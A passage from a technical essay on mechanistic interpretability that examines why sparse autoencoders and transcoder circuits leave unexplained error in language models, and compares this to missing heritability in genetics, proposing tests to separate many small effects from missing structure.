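The SAE errors in Pythia-70M held only 1–15% of the variance, so their effect on behaviour was out of proportion to their size. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so the losses compound when the SAE error is removed at every layer. For example, if each of the model's six layers kept 90% of the information the task needs, only 53% would be left at the end. By contrast, an error in an MLP's output affects only what that MLP adds to the stream.

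Removing the errors might damage the model even if they contain no missing features, because later layers then receive activations unlike any they received in training. The AI Safety Camp project found some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. When the researchers replaced the error nodes with those from a matching sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or vice versa, the model shifted towards the other verb form. The errors must therefore carry some information about the particular sentence. The researchers suggest that they hold intermediate steps of features that the model computes over several layers, which would be hard to capture with an SAE trained at a single layer.

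### Replacement and completeness scores

Anthropic researchers developed a different way to build circuits, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate what each MLP computes. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

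**ŷ**_ℓ = sum over layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · **a**_ℓ′

Here **a**_ℓ′ is the list of latent activations at layer ℓ′, and **ŷ**_ℓ is the estimated output of the MLP at layer ℓ.

The largest transcoder in "Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs, the model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest predictions by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

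To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back as error nodes and fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The output then matches the original exactly, so comparing outputs no longer reveals any remainder. They measure instead how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. They draw a graph in which active latents, input tokens and error nodes influence later latents and finally the output. For each node, they take the absolute sizes of its inputs and scale them to add up to 1. If **A** is the table of these direct influences, the total influence along paths of every length is

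**B** = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ − **I**

Error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced backwards from the output ends at either an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced back to the input tokens through latents. The completeness score is more lenient: it is the average share of a node's direct inputs that comes from latents or input tokens, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

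The examples that Ameisen and colleagues give for the 18-layer model compare cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, which imitate each MLP separately:

| | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The two scores seem to come from one example prompt and the path lengths from another, so the table is only a rough guide to typical values. Still, replacement rose much more than completeness, by 24 points compared with 2.

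Shorter paths may account for most of this difference. Suppose that every node gets the same share c of its inputs from latents or tokens, and that every path has L steps. Completeness is then c, but a path counts towards replacement only if it avoids error nodes at every step, so

replacement = c^L

Raising completeness to the power of path length gives 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer ones, both surprisingly close to the reported replacement scores. If path length fell to 2.3 but completeness stayed at 0.78, the replacement score would be 0.56. In this simplified model, shorter paths produce about four fifths of the improvement.

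Some of the shortening is useful, because models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent all of that with one latent. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph reduced to latents in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is less accurate on this point, despite its higher replacement score.

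Ameisen and colleagues compared how the original model and its replacement respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew substantially over further layers. Larger dictionaries did not fix this and gave slightly worse results in some cases. The graphs did better at a coarser level. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first latent.

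Better reconstruction does not guarantee higher replacement and completeness scores either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared three kinds of SAE on 300 conversations. The kind that scored highest on both measures had a slightly higher reconstruction error per token than the standard SAE (0.167 against 0.162).

### Failures that the scores miss

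*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate of a quarter is a subjective judgement about prompts, not a share of behaviour, so it cannot be compared directly with a replacement score of 0.61.

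On some prompts, error nodes are clearly the problem. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, that asked for malware. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal latents. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

Other failures don't show up as error nodes. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it cannot explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed information moving from option B to the answer, but not how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. A graph could have perfect replacement and completeness scores and still leave out this step. A better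 dictionary for the MLPs would not reveal it either, so it is like a variant that a genotyping chip doesn't record.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation scores are easy to interpret if components contribute separately, but often they don't. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies the ways in which components combine as ADDER, OR and AND gates, after the parts of an electronic circuit. The table shows how much of a behaviour disappears when researchers ablate two components, A and B, that together produce all of it:

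| How A and B combine | Ablate A | Ablate B | Sum of the two | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half (ADDER) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 100% | 100% | 200% | 100% |

When two components form an OR gate, a researcher who ablates one at a time will conclude that neither matters, because the remaining one still produces the behaviour. If they form an AND gate, the researcher will count the behaviour twice, because ablating either component removes all of it. Restoring one component at a time to a fully ablated model reverses the two errors, because either half of an OR gate brings back the whole behaviour, while neither half of an AND gate brings back any of it. In genetics, interactions between variants can similarly make separate effects add up to the wrong total.

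*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all of these heads at once, other heads that normally contribute little took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%, so this ablation alone would make the name movers seem almost irrelevant.

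Wang and colleagues therefore required more than high faithfulness. If K is any set of components in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the whole model equally:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference. A circuit without the backup heads might pass the ordinary test, but it would fail this one when K was the set of name movers, because the model would recover from their removal and the circuit would not. The test is difficult to run in full because 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* notes that this criterion involves searching among circuits, and proposes statistical tests that avoid the search.

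This kind of compensation, called self-repair, is not limited to one task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Later layers often made up for part of the lost effect, rarely made up for all of it, and sometimes overcorrected. The amount varied widely between prompts. One cause was the normalization step before the output. Removing a head's contribution can shrink the residual stream, and normalization then scales up everything that remains. This alone could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

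Self-repair of this sort doesn't require a dedicated backup, but it still makes components look less important than they are in the intact model. A researcher who adds up the effects of single ablations would therefore find an apparent remainder that isn't caused by a missing component.

SAEs can also add interactions of their own. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents, so a small change in one latent's score can push another in or out of the selection. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied pairs of public SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. In 74–89% of cases, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next SAE selected. In those cases, the latents that entered or left made up 73–84% of the total squared change on average.

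Standard attribution graphs assume that the same latents stay selected. For one pair of SAEs, Li found that the graphs' predictions had a median error of 74% of the true change, and that repeating the selection step with the predicted scores reduced this to 12%. But repeating the step made predictions of the model's choice of verb worse, because the latents that entered or left the selection implied a larger change than the model made. Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the SAE's selection rule rather than the model.

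### Many small contributions

Circuits can also fall short because a behaviour depends on many components that each contribute a little. Ameisen and colleagues removed the less influential nodes from the graph for a made-up acronym and counted the removed nodes as errors:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 0.43 percentage points per node, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. Geneticists found the same pattern of a few strong components and many weak ones for most traits.

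The most detailed evidence for many small contributions concerns arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3 8B uses to add, subtract, multiply and divide. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of those available, were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's performance. The total is a few thousand neurons, far more than the number of steps in a written procedure for arithmetic.

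Most of these neurons followed a simple rule of thumb. One might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when a number has a certain last digit. No single rule gives the answer, but each neuron raises the logits of the numbers that fit its rule. If one group of neurons raises the logits of answers from 88 to 97 and another raises those of answers ending in 5, 95 gets the largest combined increase. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled the neurons for a particular heuristic, the model lost more accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied than on others.

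Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics with transcoders. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the last digit of the answer along one path and its approximate size along others. When they suppressed the latents for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the approximate size was still right but the last digit was wrong. In their smaller model, 2,931 latents were prominent in two-digit addition.

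Arithmetic in neural networks resembles the genetics of height, where thousands of weak variants add up to a strong overall effect, except that researchers could say what most of the arithmetic neurons do. Researchers can therefore explain a behaviour that depends on many small contributions, provided that they know the full set of inputs and can test each component on all of them. This is feasible for two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 possible problems, but Ameisen and colleagues still mislabelled several latents when they relied on examples from ordinary text.

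### Weight-sparse models

The number of components a behaviour needs may also depend on how the model was trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which OpenAI researchers published in November 2025, describes small models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

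For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it to a fixed standard with the rest of the model mean-ablated. The sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In a sparse model, two neurons in the first layer detected the opening mark and its type, and an attention head in a later layer copied the type to the end of the quotation.

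If a task needs only a few components in one model and many more in another, the extra components aren't essential to the task. They are probably there because ordinary training spreads computations across a network. This is evidence against the idea that every behaviour is inherently a sum of thousands of small effects. The evidence is weaker for larger models, because the tasks were very simple and might have simple circuits in any model trained this way.

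The OpenAI researchers estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser gave simpler circuits but a less capable model. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not found a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model is also a different network, so its small circuits do not directly explain what an ordinary model does.

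### Neurons and transcoders compared

Even within one model, the size of a circuit depends on the units that researchers choose. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of Pythia-70M's performance on verb agreement, but fewer than 100 SAE nodes to reproduce most of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference between the two units in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP's output vector as "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before it mixes them into that output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

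With a better neuron-ranking method as well, about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 MLP neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the preference for the right verb. These circuits are as sparse as circuits made from SAE latents, and they need no error nodes because neurons are the model's own parts. However, the test ablated only MLP neurons and left attention working normally, so the 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism. Verb agreement is also a simple choice between two words, and harder behaviours may need many more neurons.

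In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested neurons more broadly. They kept only the most active neurons for each token and corrected the MLP's output with a trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, this reproduced the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although it left much more of the variance unexplained. Some of the variance that transcoders capture must therefore have little effect on those probabilities.

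With 10 to 100 active units per token, however, graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made from the Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than those made from TopK transcoders. Neurons also represented specific two-word phrases poorly. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, the transcoder latent chosen to detect the phrase was most active on text containing it, compared with almost none for neurons. Neurons can therefore give a more faithful model that is harder to read.

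### Different training runs and edited facts

If a graph shows a model's real mechanism, retraining the transcoder from a different random start should produce much the same graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many latents do not reappear. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 9,800 latents in a transcoder of about 32,000 (about 30%) had a close match in a second run. In a transcoder of about a million latents, only 22,000 (2%) did. The recurring latents in the larger transcoder were more active than most, but they made up only 14% of its activations.

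The latents that recurred were often near-copies of single neurons, as were 7,600 of the 9,800 in the narrower transcoder. The rest of the dictionary may be useful for describing the model, but much of it seems to depend on the training run. The wider dictionary had more recurring latents in total, but most of the latents it added did not reappear in the second run.

Li's results suggest that some differences between graphs may arise because training runs represent similar information but select different latents from several that are nearly tied. The graphs Li transferred between SAEs from different training runs lost much of their content if each SAE kept only its own selected latents. The lost content lay on latents just below the selection threshold.

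A graph can also become less complete when the model changes. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B to change single facts, for instance so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but left the cross-layer transcoder unchanged. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. Neither changed noticeably on prompts about related, unedited facts.

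We would expect replacement to fall more than completeness if small losses multiply along a path. But with three steps, a fall in completeness from 0.80 to 0.74 would lower replacement only from 0.51 to 0.41, about a third of the actual drop. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model did not restore the score. That text probably contained little about the edited fact, so it would have done little to teach the transcoder that fact.

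## Tests that distinguish many small effects from missing structure

An SAE's error and a circuit's shortfall could both consist of many small effects, meaning features or components of the kind that researchers already find, but each too weak or too rare to make the list. Or they could come from missing structure, meaning something the method can't express well at any size, such as a dense component, a step spread over several layers or an interaction between parts. Both are probably present, so the useful question is how much of the remainder each accounts for. For a network, the two explanations lead to different predictions:

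| Test | Many small effects | Missing structure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with dictionary width | The error keeps falling towards zero | The error levels off above zero |
| A total estimated without finding its parts | Similar errors have similar effects, and the strongest few directions explain little of this | Similar errors have unrelated effects |
| Partition by frequency | Rare features hold most of the error | Common and rare features both contribute |
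| A second instrument | It finds more features of the same kind | It finds something that SAEs represent badly at any width |
| Joint and single ablations | Separate effects add up to the joint effect | They don't add up |

A sixth test is to check the total, because a wrong total can create or hide a remainder whichever explanation is right.

### Growth with sample size or dictionary width

As sample sizes grew, studies found more variants associated with height. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* used data from 5.4 million people, and the significant variants it identified accounted for nearly all of the common-SNP heritability. That part of the missing heritability was therefore due to variants whose effects were too small to detect in earlier, smaller samples.

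Researchers have run the equivalent test on several models by widening the dictionary, with mixed results. Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. At 16,384 latents, the falling term contributes 0.125. If the curve is right, an unlimited dictionary would remove 40% of the error and leave 60%.

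Each term has more than one possible cause. The constant could be a component that falls very slowly, and the falling term could come from either rare or curved features. In the rare-feature model by Michaud and colleagues, the error falls as N^−α, where N is the dictionary width and a larger α means that frequencies drop faster from one feature to the next. They also consider curved features, where the error on each feature falls as n^−β if the SAE gives it n latents. If β is smaller than α, the total error falls as N^−β instead, because most new latents go to curved features that the SAE has already found. An exponent of about 0.3 could therefore mean many rare features, or common features that lie on surfaces of six or seven dimensions.

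The difference is in the number of distinct features the SAE finds. If each feature needs only one latent, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds ten times as many features, but with α = 1 and β = 0.3, it finds only about 4.5 times as many. Counting distinct features would be a better test than measuring the error, but researchers have no reliable way to tell whether two latents belong to the same feature.

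Unlike adding participants to a GWAS, widening a dictionary also changes the units of analysis. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents. The small SAE had only 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, yet it explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Many latents in the larger dictionary may be combinations of simpler ones, so a wider dictionary doesn't necessarily identify more features.

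### A total estimated without finding its parts

GREML attributed 45% of the variance in height to common SNPs at a time when the significant ones explained about 5%. Geneticists then applied it to many other traits. *Ubiquitous Polygenicity of Human Complex Traits* reports estimates for 49 traits in Koreans, and all but six of the estimates were distinguishable from zero.

No published study seems to have applied this method to SAE error. The sketch below shows how it could work, with invented results.

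Run a model with an SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations at one layer. At one token, i, add the error vector **e**_i back, which restores the original activation there, and record how much the loss on the next token changes. Call the change y_i. Do this for many tokens, subtract the average error vector from each **e**_i, and calculate how similar each pair of errors is:

K_ij = (**e**_i · **e**_j) / (mean squared length of the errors)

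This table of similarities, **K**, replaces the table of genetic similarity in GREML:

var(**y**) = **K**σ_g² + **I**σ_r²

Here σ_g² is the variance in the loss changes explained by the direction and size of the errors, and σ_r² is the remaining variance. The share explained is σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_r²).

Suppose the share is 0.30 and the loss changes are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The product of two tokens' loss changes should average 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 if their similarity is 0.2, and −0.06 if it is −0.2. A single pair is too noisy to give a useful estimate of the share, but 10,000 tokens provide about 50 million pairs to average over.

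The next step is to use half of the tokens to find the ten directions in the error that best predict the loss changes, then test those directions on the other half.

| All directions together | Strongest ten directions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | The SAE missed a few important directions |
| 30% | 3% | The error contains many weak directions with consistent effects |
| 2% | 1% | The effects depend on the context or on interactions, or are mostly noise |

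A result of 30% and 3% would closely resemble the genetics of height. But a dense component spread over hundreds of directions could give the same figures, so the result would not prove that the error consists of rare features. Training another SAE on the error would help distinguish these possibilities.

In the closest published experiment, Engels and colleagues restored either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error and found that restoring each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size. They compared these two large parts and did not test whether tokens with similar errors had similar effects.

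### What a linear kernel would miss

The table **K** is a linear kernel, which means that the method looks only for effects proportional to the error along fixed directions. For the loss, this is a serious limitation. *How Vector, Matrix, and Tensor Representations Shape Reconstruction Error* (2026) derives the general rule that a small error changes a measurement by approximately

**g** · **e**

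where **g** is the gradient, the sensitivity of the measurement to each coordinate. The linear kernel treats **g** as the same for every token. But if some direction makes "Paris" more likely, restoring it lowers the loss when the next word is "Paris" and raises the loss when it is "London". Over many tokens, these effects could largely cancel, and the estimate would be close to zero for a direction that the model relies on. A better outcome would be one with a fixed meaning, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" in sentences that test verb agreement.

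A linear kernel also misses effects that don't depend on the sign of the error. Suppose an SAE makes a feature too strong on some tokens, too weak on equally many others, and the right strength on the rest, and correcting either mistake lowers the loss by 0.1. If the errors are −1, 0 and 1, the improvements are 0.1, 0 and 0.1. A straight line fitted to these points is flat, so the estimated share is zero. Squaring every entry of **K** fixes this because opposite errors then count as similar. The squared kernel also covers interactions between coordinates of the same error vector.

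GREML's approach would be most useful for the squared version. An error vector with 4,000 coordinates has only 4,000 linear effects, which researchers could estimate by ordinary regression on a few hundred thousand tokens, but it has about 8 million squares and products of pairs. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, studied how much data it takes to estimate the share of variance that the best linear function could explain, without finding the function. If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, the number of examples needed grows only as the square root of the number of inputs. The square root of 8 million is about 2,800, so several thousand tokens might be enough.

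SAE errors vary much less evenly across directions than this. Kong and Valiant also prove that if the inputs can vary arbitrarily unevenly, no method can reliably distinguish a perfect linear relationship from pure noise unless there are roughly as many examples as input variables. This is because the signal could lie entirely in directions along which the inputs hardly vary.

*Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* raised hidden relatedness as a concern about GREML, and a similar concern applies here. Two tokens from the same article may have similar errors and losses simply because they share a topic. Using one token per article would remove the most obvious cases, but tokens from different articles on the same subject could still be related.

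### Partition by frequency

Wainschtein and colleagues traced nearly a quarter of the heritability they recovered to rare variants. The variants already identified would have been a poor guide to this share. In its summary of the 2018 meeting on missing heritability, the US genome research institute (NHGRI, 2019) counted almost 5,000 known common variants with small effects but only about 24 rare ones, less than 1% of the discoveries, although for a different set of traits. Similarly, the frequencies of the latents an SAE has learned are a poor guide to the frequencies of the features it has missed.

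Researchers have run part of this test on networks. Michaud and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which SAEs acquired latents for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur in text. Rare concepts are therefore among those SAEs miss, but the study doesn't measure how much of the error they account for.

To measure that share, researchers could draw up a list of concepts with known frequencies, train a classifier to find each concept's direction in the activations and calculate how much of the variance along that direction is left in the SAE error. For example, suppose the list has 100 concepts that each occur on one token in 100 and 100,000 concepts that each occur on one token in a million, all equally strong and at right angles to one another. If the SAE misses 5% of the variance of the common concepts and 90% of the variance of the rare ones, their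 contributions to the error are about

100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05

100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.90 = 0.09

and the rare concepts hold nearly two thirds of the error from the list. With only 10,000 rare concepts, they would hold about 15%. The answer thus depends heavily on how many rare features exist, and a list of named concepts can't include features that nobody has thought of. Geneticists didn't have this problem, because a sequenced genome shows how common each variant is even if nobody knows what the variant does.

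### A second instrument with different blind spots

Sequencing found rare variants that arrays could not detect, which showed that part of height's missing heritability had been a measurement problem. The most complete equivalent in networks is the chess experiment. The best SAEs scored 0.48 when a single latent had to match each fact about the board, while simple classifiers scored 0.98.

Shi and colleagues report that the best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board when researchers could combine several latents for each fact. The classifiers again scored 0.98, and SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored 0.01. The two scoring rules aren't strictly comparable, but most of the apparent loss seems to come from SAEs splitting a fact among several latents.

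Ordinary text, unlike chess, has no known list of facts to look for. For language models, a promising second instrument is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues used to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens finds directions by measuring how changes in the activations affect the model's later output, so it shouldn't overlook a direction just because the activations vary little along it. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which the researchers split the vector for a concept into the part that the lens identified, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. When they swapped the lens part for that of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest.

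Nobody seems to have used the lens to test what an SAE leaves out. Researchers could make the same swap using only the lens part of the SAE's reconstruction, and then only the lens part of its error. If swaps in the error often changed the answer, the SAE would be missing information the model uses. If they rarely did, a large FVU would be less worrying. Repeating the test with wider SAEs would show whether the missing information consisted of features that more latents could capture.

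### Joint and single ablations

Geneticists have looked for interactions mainly by testing whether separate effects add up. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive variance typically makes up more than half of all genetic variance and often nearly all of it. The more recent *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale* looked for genes where two altered copies have a different effect from what one copy would suggest. Among 395,517 people, only 11 of about 107,000 gene-trait pairs showed a significant deviation. But few people carry two rare damaging copies of the same gene, so the search could have missed many real effects.

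The nearest test in networks is by Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they chose the 16 most active latents at one token and removed a random subset, keeping each latent with a probability of one half. They measured the model's behaviour for 384 subsets and used 256 of them to fit two formulas. One gave each latent a separate effect, and the other added an effect for each of the 120 pairs. They then tested the formulas on the other 128 subsets:

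additivity residual = mean squared prediction error / variance of the behaviour

A residual of 0.05 means the formula explains 95% of the variation caused by removing latents. Across six simple behaviours in three models, separate effects often explained most of the variation. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was about 0.02. When Ma and colleagues replaced the latents with random combinations of them, the median rose to 0.12, so how well effects add up depends partly on the units researchers choose.

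Ma and colleagues also added 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B, in various combinations, and measured its responses to 1,400 exam questions. Here the directions' separate effects explained much less of the variation, leaving 64% unexplained. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%, part of which is probably estimation error, since the formula has 137 coefficients. Even so, interactions clearly mattered more than when Ma and colleagues removed latents that were already active.

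A strong interaction can leave only a small residual. Take an OR gate made of two latents, either of which is enough to produce a behaviour. If each latent is independently present half of the time, their separate effects explain two thirds of the behaviour's variance. If each is present 90% of the time, the separate effects explain only 18%. Hill and colleagues make a similar argument about allele frequencies. Researchers should therefore report both the residual and how often they removed each component.

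Ma and colleagues kept the SAE error in place in every trial, so nobody has yet run this test on the remainder itself. A simple extension would treat the error as a seventeenth component and remove it in half of the trials. If its effect depended heavily on which latents were present, adding more latents with fixed, separate effects would not fully explain the behaviour.

The experiment also covered only one token and one layer at a time, but backup components often lie in different layers. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that networks may encode some kinds of phenomena redundantly more often than others. If so, removing one component at a time would give a picture of the network that is biased as well as incomplete.

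### A check of the total

For several traits, sibling regression and RDR gave lower heritability estimates than twin studies did, so some of the seemingly missing heritability may never have existed. Estimates of SNP heritability can also be biased, and *Open problems in human trait genetics* notes that some critics consider heritability itself ill-posed.

Researchers have run this check on SAEs and found an error in the opposite direction. An inflated twin estimate makes the remainder look too large because it adds variance that no genetic variant can explain. For the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, the remainder looked far too small because massive activations put most of the variance along one dominant direction, which an SAE reconstructs easily.

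Even with the dominant direction removed, the total still measures variance rather than what the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which Braun and colleagues examined a layer whose highest-variance direction had no detectable effect on the model's output after the first token. A standard SAE used 593 latents to represent that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Counting only variance that affects behaviour would be more useful, but the total would depend on which behaviours researchers chose to measure, and the field has no agreed list.

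### Where the comparison with genetics fails

Comparing networks with genomes can be informative despite their differences, because each difference affects only some of the tests.

Researchers have far more control over neural networks than geneticists have over human genomes. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a level of access that is impossible in biological systems, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that researchers can observe everything in a network and run any counterfactual experiment. Geneticists can't edit people's genomes to measure the effect on height, so they rely on statistical estimates. The tests are therefore easier to run on networks, and some of the statistics are unnecessary, since researchers who can collect millions of tokens don't need GREML to estimate a few thousand linear effects.

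A more basic problem is that heritability concerns differences between people, whereas a circuit is supposed to explain how a model produces an output. A component that does the same thing on every prompt may be essential and still explain no variance. SAE error measured over many tokens resembles a trait measured over many people, so the tests of dictionary width, frequency and the total effect make sense for it, but they make little sense for a graph of a single prompt. Joint ablation works in both cases, because the variation comes from removing different components, not from comparing different prompts.

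Genetic variants are also discrete and exist independently of the analysis, while an SAE's latents depend on how it is trained. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. A small penalty on the size of the latents' activations raised the share of important latents with a match from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction quality. Much of the instability therefore came from the training objective rather than the model. The choice of objective can affect any test that counts latents or sorts them by frequency.

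The GREML-style estimate is much less vulnerable, because the similarity between two error vectors doesn't depend on how they are divided into latents. The estimate would change between training runs only if the errors changed. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that failed to recur lay mostly within a smaller set of dimensions that did recur. A test defined on those dimensions could give stable results even when the individual latents differ between runs.

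Siblings differ by chance in how much DNA they share. *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability* (Visscher, Medland and colleagues, 2006) used this variation as a natural experiment. Nothing similar randomizes the features in ordinary text, where "Paris" and "France" tend to occur together. In the GREML-style calculation, a direction could therefore appear to affect the loss only because it occurs with another direction that does.

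Researchers can avoid this by randomizing which directions they restore. They could divide each error vector into many parts and restore a random half. Geneticists do something similar with organisms they can breed. *Finding the sources of missing heritability in a yeast cross* (2012) used a large panel of yeast offspring to measure heritability accurately and look for its sources under controlled conditions.

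Random ablation removes half of an activation's parts, and the result may be unlike anything the network normally processes. The network's response may then reveal little about how it handles ordinary text. Breeding avoids this problem because the offspring are living yeast. Ma and colleagues found some evidence that ablation is affected by it. When they removed only half of each latent's contribution, the latents' separate effects predicted the ranking of the results better in eight of nine cases. Some of the interactions in their main experiment may therefore reflect the size of the intervention more than how the model normally combines its features.
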